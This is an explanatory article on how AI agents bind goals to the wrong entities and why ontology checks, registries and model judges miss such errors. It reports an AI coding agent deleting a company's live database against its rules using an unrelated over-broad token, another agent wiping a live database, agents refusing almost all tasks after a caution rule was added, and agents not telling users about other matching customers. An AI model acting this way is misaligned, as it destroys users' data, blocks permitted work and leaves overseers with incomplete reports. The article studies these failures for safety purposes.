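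Adding a rule to the agent's instructions worked even worse. The researchers added a note to the search results saying that other customers might match, and told agents not to treat a name and zip code as proof of identity when they saw it. The newest models avoided changing the wrong account by not changing accounts at all. When there was no second customer, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67. The second result predicts this outcome for a check that has no new information to use.

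How often this happens in practice depends partly on how many real tools hide matches. Zhao and colleagues had models read the code of 418 lookup tools. About 40 percent of the general-use tools that limit the number of results gave no sign that there might be more. The underlying service usually did provide a sign, but the tool dropped it. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten results, so an agent would see both of two matching customers. With a limit of ten, it could still miss the right customer if more than ten matched. Only four of the 418 tools clearly return just the first match, and three of those come from tests for AI agents. The error rate of one in four therefore applies to a rare design.

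### Deleting a live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but that volume held the live data.

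When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. If this is accurate, the agent's entity model was wrong about which system the volume belonged to. This diagnosis is uncertain because a model's later explanation may not describe what actually led to its action. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is broadly consistent with the diagnosis. It notes that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging, or misunderstand the difference.

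The wrong target was only one of several causes. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. The incident was not a pure entity binding failure by Suresh Babu and Indukuri's definition, because deletion was the wrong action whatever the target. The error about the volume explains the size of the loss better than the decision to delete. If the volume had belonged only to staging, the agent would still have broken its rules, but the company would have lost test data instead of its customers' bookings.

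The agent also had far too much access. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked the command whatever the agent believed.

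Railway's system carried out the command immediately, without asking for confirmation. People who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but this delay did not apply to commands sent directly by programs. The deletion also appeared to erase the backups, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

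Such a delay would let an agent use the third route in the look-or-ask standard, acting and then telling the user while there is still time to undo the action. But agents can't be relied on to tell the user. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a version of the flight task in which they could reverse the action. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two matches, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The delay is still useful if a person notices the missing data, as Crane did within minutes.

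A smaller accident in July 2026 is closer to a pure binding failure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had permission to run commands and repair the structure of a website's database. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. Comparing the versions was a reasonable part of the job, but the agent gave the command the live database instead of a disposable one.

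The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database with no restrictions, so excessive access was again part of the cause. The command wiped all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews, although the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources. Two tables disappeared completely because the files the command used to rebuild the database were outdated and didn't include them.

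## Carrying a goal from one set of entities to another

In the cases so far, the person and the agent mostly agreed on what kinds of things exist, and the agent was wrong about individual things. A goal can also go wrong when the person who sets it and the agent that pursues it divide the world into different kinds of things. The same can happen when an agent accepts a goal, then learns more and revises its categories, so that the goal refers to things its model no longer contains.

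### Inferring wants from behavior

A city might notice that few families on one street apply for a grant and conclude that they don't want it, when they have never heard of it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) warns against making this inference about federal aid and studies the general problem behind it.

They start from inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an observer works out what someone wants from what they do. The observer sees a path, ζ, and calculates how probable each possible reward function R is (∝ means "is proportional to"):

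P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To get P(ζ | R), the observer works out how likely someone with reward R would be to take each step if they planned almost perfectly. This calculation uses T, the true probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. It therefore assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the place. Rane and colleagues drop that assumption. Their demonstrator plans with T̃, a simplified picture of the world that they call a construal, and the observer infers the reward and the construal together:

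P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

One example is a person standing in a bike lane. An observer that assumes the person knows what the lane is for could conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

To test the idea, Rane and colleagues built mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blue blocks stand in the way, but some have light blue notches that people can walk through. A person who doesn't notice the notches treats the whole block as a wall. In the hardest case, the person prefers pink but misses the notches. They can reach pink in the first of three mazes, but it seems blocked in the other two, so they settle for yellow there.

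Suppose, for illustration, that people go to the goal they like less 5 percent of the time when both seem reachable. An observer sees someone go to pink once and yellow twice, and assumes that everyone sees the notches. A person who prefers pink would make these trips with probability 0.95 × 0.05², and a person who prefers yellow with probability 0.05 × 0.95². The odds are 19 to 1 for yellow, so the observer is 95 percent sure of the wrong answer. Now suppose the observer also considers that people may miss the notches, and starts with equal odds on all four combinations of preference and awareness. The most likely explanation is then that the person prefers pink but missed the notches, so only yellow seemed reachable in two of the mazes. The probability that the person prefers pink is now 91 percent.

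The simulated observers in the experiment showed the same pattern. When the person preferred pink but had not noticed the notches, the model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to a preference for yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink. In the other three cases, where the person noticed the notches or preferred yellow, the two models did about equally well.

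Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. At least 98 percent got the preference right in the three easy cases, and 70 percent did in the hard one. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint model (0.97) than with the reward-only model (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who misses them, so the study shows that people can make this inference after a strong hint. Even with the hint, 30 percent got the hard case wrong, so a person who checks an agent's conclusions might make the same mistake as the agent.

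*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align their values. The mazes support the narrower claim that knowing what the walker had noticed mattered only when a feature they had missed cut them off from what they wanted.

### How large the loss can be

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the cost of ignoring construals:

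performance gap ≤ γ × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

The performance gap is the difference in total discounted reward on the true task between an agent that accounts for the construal when learning and one that doesn't. γ is the discount factor, as before, and Rmax is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The mismatch, d, measures how far T̃ is from T, on a scale from 0 to 2. For each state and action, the observer adds up the absolute differences in the probability of every possible next state, and d is the largest of these sums.

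With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. If d is 0.2, the limit is 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 18, which allows nearly the worst possible loss. In the mazes, one missed notch makes d equal to 2, because a step that would certainly succeed in the real maze would certainly fail in the walker's picture of it. The formula then gives a limit of 180, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 20.

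The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with an expert who tries to reach a good place but accidentally ends up in a bad one, say, 10 percent of the time. A learner copies how often the expert visits each place. The learner's world has no accidents, so to match the expert it has to go to the bad place on purpose 10 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9, the learner loses 1.8 points by doing this, while the formula's limit is 18. Both papers call the limit tight, but here it is ten times the actual loss. The example confirms only that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch.

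Viano and colleagues also train a learner to handle worst cases by letting an imaginary opponent take over some of its moves. In their grid tests, this improved performance when the two worlds differed a lot and sometimes reduced it slightly when they were similar. Setting the opponent's strength well requires a rough idea of how much the worlds differ, which is hard to get if nobody suspects that the walker has missed anything.

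### From mazes to traffic

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach to try to infer which objects a driver tends to ignore. In one test, a simulated driver often overlooked ice. The researchers gave ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the true rewards, and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust how random and how patient the driver was. Adding a liking for ice couldn't reproduce the effects of overlooking it. The best imitation was more erratic than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly used one of two icy patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

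They then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company. About 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover the biases reliably. This test is far more realistic than a maze, but the method was given the true rewards and only had to infer the biases, while a grant agent would usually have to infer both. The researchers also didn't test the method on real people's driving.

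In a simpler test, biases about parked cars were harder to infer than biases about ice or traffic cones, because hitting a parked car has such serious consequences that drivers tend to pay attention to parked cars anyway. An observer may therefore struggle most to identify the blind spots that could lead to the worst mistakes.

Both methods assume that the observer knows about everything the person might have noticed, but sometimes the person knows more. For example, a clerk who sends separate letters to households A and B looks wasteful to an agent that lists them as one household. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) proposes that when an observer can't settle on a hidden belief or goal that explains someone's behavior, the observer can take this as a cue to look for something unknown in the environment. The proposal is about how people understand each other, so it would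 need testing before a database agent relied on it.

### Asking for something the agent sees differently

People also state goals directly, and what they leave out depends on what they believe about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea, but the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The paper defines the stated goal as misaligned if the robot has any plan that achieves it but not what the user really wants.

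The user also suggests a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs to the good leaves, and makes the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still learn from the plan. It works out what the user thinks would be true afterwards: there is tea, it contains good leaves, and the robot used a ladder. If the plan would satisfy the user, everything they want must be on that list. The robot can then ask about individual items and learn that the leaves matter and the ladder doesn't.

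Asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't work as well, because people don't mention requirements they can't imagine anyone missing, such as that tea should contain water. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) likewise traces badly chosen reward functions to users' mistaken beliefs about an agent and their limited ability to predict what it will do.

The tea method assumes that the user and the robot describe the world with the same basic facts, although Mechergui and Sreedharan think other methods could relax this assumption. It seriously limits the method's use for the grant office, because an agent with a single entry for A and B has no separate fact "B has been paid" and so can't ask whether the office cares about that fact.

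### When the agent changes its own model

An agent that later discovers B has a different problem, because its goal refers to an old entry that its new model doesn't contain. De Blanc's method for such cases translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, which already have scores under the goal.

In both models, the agent can't see the state of the world directly. Each model gives the probability of moving between states after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when it changes models, so it can use them to compare the two.

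De Blanc wants the translation, φ, to depend on the models' structure and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close. To find φ, de Blanc introduces a second translation from the old model to the new one. If the two translations are good, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. A program measures how badly each pair of translations fails these tests and searches for the pair with the smallest total error.

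In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the cells in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the original four cells.

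| New cell | Old cell | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the obvious answer for the right end, which the agent can recognize in both models. For the other goal, it sends the agent to new cell 4. That's correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right end", but wrong if they meant "third from the left". In the old corridor, both descriptions fit the same cell, so the original scores don't show which one the programmer meant.

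De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large models. The search can also get stuck, and different runs gave different answers. De Blanc leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously. Another open question is whether to treat uncertainty about which model is right separately from uncertainty about the state of the world.

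For the grant agent, a faithful translation could preserve the original mistake. If φ counts a payment to either A or B as a payment to their old combined entry, paying A alone still earns the full score. De Blanc's method is meant to preserve the goal the agent had, which in this case differs from what the office wants.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

In AI alignment, this is part of the ontology identification problem, the problem of keeping a goal attached to the right things however the agent comes to describe the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains it using the diamond-making program. Although diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, a programmer could still fail to specify it for either of two reasons.

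The programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Even if they define carbon by its protons, and protons by quarks, quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered.

The other is an unknown representation. The programmer may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the agent's model. The model might predict everything the agent's camera will see, yet contain nothing that a person could recognize as a diamond. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because the agent could put such pictures in front of its own camera.

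The grant office would have the first difficulty if it wasn't sure what makes a group of people a household. It would have the second if it had a perfect definition but couldn't tell which parts of the agent's memory represented households. More research into families wouldn't fix the second difficulty.

According to Arbital, changes in representation will probably cause trouble long before changes in physics do, since an agent may find a more efficient way to store what it already knows. This could be routine for an agent that manages its own database. It might replace its table of households with tables of people and addresses, and any goal defined in terms of households would then have to be redefined, even though the agent had learned nothing new about the city.

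Arbital calls giving a goal such a new meaning utility rebinding. Common sense suggests that a program that learns about protons should start counting nuclei with six of them as carbon. But once it also knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. It can't determine by experiment whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is what the programmer wanted. The office must make the same kind of choice about roommates who share only some expenses.

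Arbital suggests that the program could search each new model for something with the structure of diamond, or look for whatever caused the pictures that people labeled "diamond". If several things fit, it should ask its programmers. But it also needs to recognize the programmers after its model changes. If it represented them as arrangements of atoms, it might have to solve the same problem for them before it could ask them.

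*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many separate problems, some about the level of detail and others about context. For example, replacing households with individual people changes the level of detail, while adopting the tax office's definition of a household changes the context. A method that handles one kind of change well may not help with the other.

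### An agent that never changes its categories

One reply to de Blanc is that many agents would never face this crisis. If an agent's beliefs and goal both use one fixed set of categories, it has no way to abandon them. New evidence either confuses it more and more or leads it to build ever stranger explanations from the old categories. Its goal stays well defined and never needs to be translated. The diamond program, for example, explains quantum experiments by positing an enormous computer made of atoms.

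An ordinary database can force an agent to do the same. Suppose the grant office's system allows only one household per address. When a second surname turns up on the mail and a second application then arrives, the agent can file the surname as an alias and the application as a duplicate. It can fit both into its records without ever adding household B.

The reply is right that the goals of agents with fixed categories won't suddenly become meaningless. But a well-defined goal can still refer to the wrong things. These agents may also be harder to correct. De Blanc's agent can't plan until someone or something translates its goal, which gives people a chance to check the translation. An agent with fixed categories keeps planning without a translation, so people don't get that chance.

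The reply also doesn't cover agents that rewrite their own memories, as some language-model agents do, or agents that reason with flexible concepts but make payments from a rigid table.

### Whether agents learn the right concepts anyway

The diamond example may make the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts programmers to write a definition by hand. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that an agent should instead learn what a word refers to. The agent could then use the same process by which it learned the meaning of "programmer" to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics.

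Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer some mathematical support for this optimism. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable must have a counterpart in Bob's model if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the variable, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂.
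- Redundancy: she can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Bob's variable has to satisfy only mediation, which means it must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's variable satisfies redundancy, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob can work it out from his own variable. Alice can't get this guarantee with a weaker condition. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so hers has to be recoverable from each of them alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

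De Blanc uses temperature to illustrate how a goal might lose its meaning when an agent moves from classical to quantum physics. Once a gas has settled to an even temperature, distant regions of it are independent of each other except for the temperature they share. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests that a goal about temperature could keep its meaning, if both models predict the same measurements and the quantum model also explains what the regions have in common.

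Households are a worse fit because, if the observations are two records of the same household, redundancy requires each record alone to reveal which household it describes. That is close to requiring the reliable household number the office lacks. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that variables of this kind don't always exist.

They also argue that shared concepts are largely the default in practice, since babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain concepts that people can recognize, and researchers have successfully combined parts of different networks. This evidence concerns general concepts such as "dog" or "family". An agent could share the office's exact concept of a family and still not know whether r3 belongs to the Riveras or to their neighbors.

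Others doubt the broader claim. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, give formal proofs of several of the theoretical results behind it, but criticize the research program's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that we shouldn't expect very different systems to converge on the same concepts. Even temperature depends on someone's choice of which details of the gas to ignore. Administrative categories depend on such choices much more, since a legislature can change what counts as a household.

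### When one household becomes two

Suppose the agent lists the Rivera family as one household, with records r1, r2 and r3. In January, a clerk tells it to pay the Riveras 500 dollars a month and never to shut off their water. In June, a lease shows that r3 describes a second Rivera family in another apartment. Both instructions now refer to an entry that has become two. The agent could follow any of these rules:

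| Rule | Monthly payment | Water | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the instruction to both families | $500 each | Both protected | Spending doubles without approval |
| Divide it between them | $250 each | Impossible to divide | Both may get the wrong amount |
| Leave it with the old ID number | $500 to one family | One protected | The software's numbering picks the family |
| Follow the record the clerk was reading | $500 to the family in that record | That family protected | Needs a log, and the clerk may have read several records |
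| Apply the clerk's description again | $500 to each family that fits | Each family that fits | "The Riveras" fits both |
| Stop and ask | Nothing until someone answers | No protection until someone answers | Families wait, and staff have to answer |

The same rule can be sensible for one instruction and harmful for the other. Copying the water protection to both families costs the city little, while stopping to ask could leave a sick person without water. Copying the payment costs an extra 500 dollars every month. A reasonable default would be to protect both families immediately, keep paying the family that already receives the money, and ask the clerk which family the payment was meant for. If it was meant for the other family, at least one more payment would go to the wrong one, but suspending payments could leave a family without money it depends on.

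The clerk may not be able to say which family they meant, because in January the clerk also thought there was only one. As with the tea, a more specific question would help. If the clerk ordered the protection because someone in the home relies on a medical device, the agent can find out which family that is. If the payment was for low-income households, each family may qualify separately, and the agent should check both incomes.

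The agent also has to deal with the five payments it has made by June, which total 2,500 dollars and all went to the account in r1. If each family was entitled to the grant, the city may owe the second family the same amount, but none of the rules in the table determines whether it does.

Asking staff about every instruction could become impractical. If a database cleanup splits 200 entries and each has three standing instructions, staff would face 600 questions. The agent could answer many of these itself if it had saved the clerk's wording, the reason for each instruction, and the records the clerk was looking at. If it had saved only an ID number, it couldn't follow the clerk's record or apply the description again, and would have to copy or divide the instruction, rely on the numbering, or ask.

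## Why checks built from the agent's own model miss its errors

Only a lease showed that the Riveras were two families. Developers want software to find such mistakes before an agent acts, so many now check the agent's work against an ontology or a list of known entities. Such a check can find contradictions between the agent's action and its model, but there may be none if the model is consistent, even when it is wrong.

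Suppose the grant agent has merged households A and B. A program could check that every record belongs to exactly one household, that every household has exactly one payment, and that each payment goes to an address on file. The merged list passes all three tests. A check that uses only the agent's list and its planned action can't determine whether r3 belongs with r1 and r2. The gate that received only one of two people called Alex had the same limitation.

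A check that goes back to the original rows can do better, because the rows may contain details that the agent dropped when it grouped them. A rule from outside can also help. If someone has told the program that a household has only one address, and r3 has a different address from r1, the merged entry breaks the rule. The vetoes that kept restaurants with different phone numbers apart worked this way. So internal checks can catch errors, but only when the wrong model breaks a rule that somebody thought to write down.

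### A query about Dublin

Orzechowski and colleagues give a small invented example. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, and an agent answers questions by writing queries that follow those links. In the example's ontology, only people have birth dates, no city is a person, and "birthplace" links a person to a place. The agent gets three questions about Dublin.

| Question | What the agent's query asks for | Right query? | Result of the check |
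|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | No | Flagged, because a city can't have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Yes | Flagged, because the ontology doesn't list "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | No | Passed |

The third query returns a list of people, which is the right kind of answer to the question. It links people to a place, as the ontology allows, so every type fits. Every fact it returns may be true. The query is still wrong because it doesn't match the question, which isn't in the ontology.

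### Three ontologies as checkers

*Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024) describes an early version of this kind of check. If a query breaks the ontology's rules, a language model receives a list of the problems and rewrites the query. This repeats until the query passes or the system stops trying. The paper's assessment is optimistic: "when we get the wrong answer, we know it."

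Orzechowski and colleagues tested that kind of confidence on UniProt, a public knowledge graph about proteins. They compared ontologies from three sources. The curated one came from UniProt's publishers. The data-derived one listed the combinations of types and properties that occur at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from a summary of the data. Because the model might remember UniProt's published ontology, they also had it write three masked versions from a summary that replaced the real names with meaningless labels.

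Seven models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of their answers contained a query that the checks could examine. The researchers also added faults to correct queries, for example by swapping one property for another. The table gives the percentage that each check flagged.

| Check | Real wrong answers | Real right answers | Artificial faults | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
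| Flag any query that returns nothing | 2.5 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Curated ontology | 18.9 | 16.8 | 60.1 | 15.0 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2 | 3.5 | 75.6 | 9.7 |
| Model-written, masked (three versions) | 5.0 | 1.8 | 55.2–56.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Model-written, unmasked (three versions) | 6.7–43.4 | 3.2–24.3 | 54.5–69.6 | 1.2–29.4 |

The curated check flagged wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. Of the answers it flagged, 17.1 percent were wrong, compared with about 15.5 percent of all answers, and the difference could be due to chance. The full set of rules from the 2024 paper did no better, flagging 88 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones.

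All of these checks perform much better on artificial faults than on the agents' own errors. Most of the artificial faults produced queries that returned nothing, so an agent could have noticed the problem without an ontology, but almost all of the agents' own wrong answers came with plausible results. A developer who tested a check only on artificial faults could expect it to catch most errors and then find that it caught fewer than one in five of the agents' own.

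Some kinds of artificial fault were much harder to catch than others:

| Fault | Number | Curated | Data-derived | Model-written, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Item swapped for one of a different type | 6,413 | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Constant swapped for another of the same type | 1,554 | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 245 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

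A change of meaning keeps the form of the query but changes what it retrieves, such as the smallest value instead of the largest. These three kinds of ontology caught none of these changes. The third row matters most for an agent that acts on particular things, because it covers queries about the wrong entity when that entity is real and of the right type. An agent that writes to the wrong Alex makes the same kind of error.

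One unmasked ontology seems to be an exception. It flagged 25.7 percent of the changes of meaning and 17.2 percent of the same-type swaps, but it flagged an even larger share of correct queries, 29.4 percent.

### When the ontology is the one at fault

The study also includes cases where a check disagrees with the data and the check is wrong. UniProt's ontology specifies decimal numbers for a property called "maximum", but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. The ontology of Rhea, a graph about chemical reactions, omits four properties that its data uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each, so the check flags an agent every time it uses one of them correctly.

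On a private graph of nearly a billion facts, the curated check wrongly flagged between 56 and 73 percent of correct answers for the six models with enough answers to compare. Much of the data used different names from the ontology, so an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, but the false alarm rate then rose to between 70 and 85 percent. Presumably, matching the names let the check apply more of its rules to data that didn't follow them.

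Deriving the rules from the data avoids much of this. In a comparison the researchers had registered in advance, the data-derived ontology raised fewer false alarms on UniProt. But an ontology made this way treats whatever is common as correct. If a city's database contained dozens of merged households, each with two leases, a rule learned from it would accept a household with two leases.

Checking an agent's answers against the same ontology it was given doesn't help much either. The curated check caught 14.3 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers from agents that had the curated ontology in their prompts than from agents that had the data-derived one. The data-derived check caught 4.8 points fewer from agents that had the data-derived ontology than from agents that had the curated one. This is probably because agents tend not to break rules they have read, so the errors they still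 make are ones the rules allow.

Orzechowski and colleagues didn't plan this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated. The result isn't a reason to leave the ontology out of the prompt, since preventing an error is better than catching it. An alternative is to put one ontology in the prompt and use a different one as the check. With the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one as the check, a single retry after each flag raised accuracy on UniProt by one point on average. On a graph of corporate data, the same arrangement lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8, by 3.8 points.

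### Asking a model to judge

A language model can read the question as well as the query, so it can detect that "who founded Dublin" and "who was born in Dublin" are different questions. Orzechowski and colleagues used each agent's own model to judge the agent's answers. The judge caught 40.3 percent of the wrong answers, about twice as many as the curated check, but also flagged 16.2 percent of the right ones. Of the answers it flagged, 31 percent were wrong.

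When agents got one retry for each answer the judge flagged, they fixed 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 right ones. With the curated check they fixed 28 and spoiled 5, even though a larger share of its flags were false alarms. Agents apparently found the judge's reasons more persuasive than a complaint about a broken rule, even when the judge was wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that models correcting their own reasoning after a single self-check per round spoiled more answers than they fixed.

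The balance would be different if the agents were wrong more often. On 170 human-written questions about UniProt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 11.8 percent right. When nearly nine in ten answers are wrong, most of the answers a judge flags are wrong, and there are few right answers to spoil. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how often an agent errs before deciding whether to let a judge send it back to try again.

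Judges did far better on artificial faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught about 98 percent of them, including all 41 changes of meaning they saw. These faults were easier to catch and some of the agents were weaker models, which must explain part of the gap between 98 and 40 percent. But models also accept their own mistakes more often than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

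### Why more checks may not help

A series of weak checks lets through far more wrong answers when the checks tend to make the same mistakes than when they err independently. Han (2026) calculates the difference in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* for answers that must pass every check. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and each of ten checks wrongly accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones on average. If the checks err independently, about 6 in every million answers that pass are wrong. If their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.8 percent of the answers that pass are wrong, roughly 3,000 times as many.

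The later checks add little because the errors that reach them are the ones that already fooled the earlier checks. If some errors fool every check, there is also a ceiling. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right to begin with, and *s* the share of wrong answers that every check accepts. If the checks never reject a right answer, then however many there are,

share of accepted answers that are right ≤ p / (p + (1 − p)s)

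If 80 percent of an agent's household lists are right, and a quarter of the wrong ones contain only errors that no check can detect (*s* = 0.25), then at most 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 94 percent, of the lists that pass the checks are right. If all of the wrong lists are internally consistent and the checks use only the lists, *s* is 1 and the ceiling is 80 percent, so the agent is no more reliable than it would be without checks.

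Real checks also reject some right answers. Han shows that adding more checks can then make matters worse, if errors that almost always pass are more common than right answers that almost always pass. These results are theoretical and were tested on simulated data. Han's main practical advice is to use checks that fail in different ways, by changing the model, the type of input or the source of evidence. Changing the model may not be enough. Han cites a 2026 study in which a panel of nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

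Sometimes a model has the knowledge to find its error but doesn't use it. Han cites work by Tsui on 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from elsewhere. Presenting the agent's list to it as somebody else's work might help with a careless merge, but it wouldn't help if the rows contain no information that distinguishes the two households.

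### Rejecting names that aren't on the list

Some systems refuse to act on anything missing from a fixed list, rather than trying to judge an answer. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives an example from a simulated aerospace factory. Someone asked an agent about defects at the bonding station. The agent searched for a station called "BOND-1", found nothing, and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station's real identifier was S4, and it had the most defect reports on the line that week.

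Chethan's solution is to look up every identifier in an ontology before a query runs. The system rejects "BOND-1" and returns the valid options, S1 to S6, and the agent tries again with S4. Chethan tested this with one model, Qwen3-32B, on 72 questions about six simulated operations, including a drug factory and a warehouse. The model invented identifiers in 43 percent of cases when it could enter any text, and in none when it had to choose from the ontology.

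The zero follows from the design, as Chethan points out, and a list of permitted values would probably have achieved most of it. The fuller ontology also records facts about each station, such as which defects can occur there, but the experiment didn't measure what those facts add. The model also chose the right identifier all 72 times, a good result, though most of the simulated operations had only six stations with distinct jobs. The model might do worse with two bonding stations, and if it chose S3 when the user meant S4, the lookup would still accept it.

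The check would also miss an error in the list itself. Chethan describes a temperature sensor that three engineering teams each call by a different name: TT-4201, %IW64 and ReflowZone4. The ontology is supposed to record that these names refer to one device. If it listed three devices instead, an agent told to replace each sensor could order three replacements, and every identifier in the order would be valid.

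*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) proves a similar limit for tools. Iyer's check compares each call with a registry of the tools that exist and the inputs they accept. It rejected all 322 faulty calls that ten models made in the main test. But if an agent calls the wrong tool with inputs that tool accepts, no check against the registry can reject the call, because only the user's intention makes it wrong and the registry doesn't contain that intention. The same argument applies to people and accounts. It fits the office tests by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, where agents that had to act chose a valid but wrong target about a quarter of the time.

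Iyer also acknowledges that the program that counted the faulty calls used the same registry as the program that rejected them. If the registry had a mistake, neither program would detect it, and the score would still be perfect.

*AgentLTL* (2026) uses a less rigid rule, which requires every entity in an agent's final answer to have appeared in the results of an earlier tool call. This also stops an agent from making up a customer, but not from using the wrong customer if the lookup returned it.

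### Ontologies that repair themselves

Other agents revise their ontology when it leads to mistakes. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes OaK, a system that works in rounds. A language model drafts the categories and fields for a task, and a logic program rejects drafts that contradict themselves. The system then fills in the entities, writes small functions for searching them, and lets an agent attempt some training tasks. A second model, the judge, reads the agent's attempts and official scores and proposes repairs for the next round. After at most five rounds, the system freezes the result and uses it on new tasks.

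The table shows the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. The basic agent uses tools but has no ontology.

| Test | Basic agent | Best rival method | OaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trips | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
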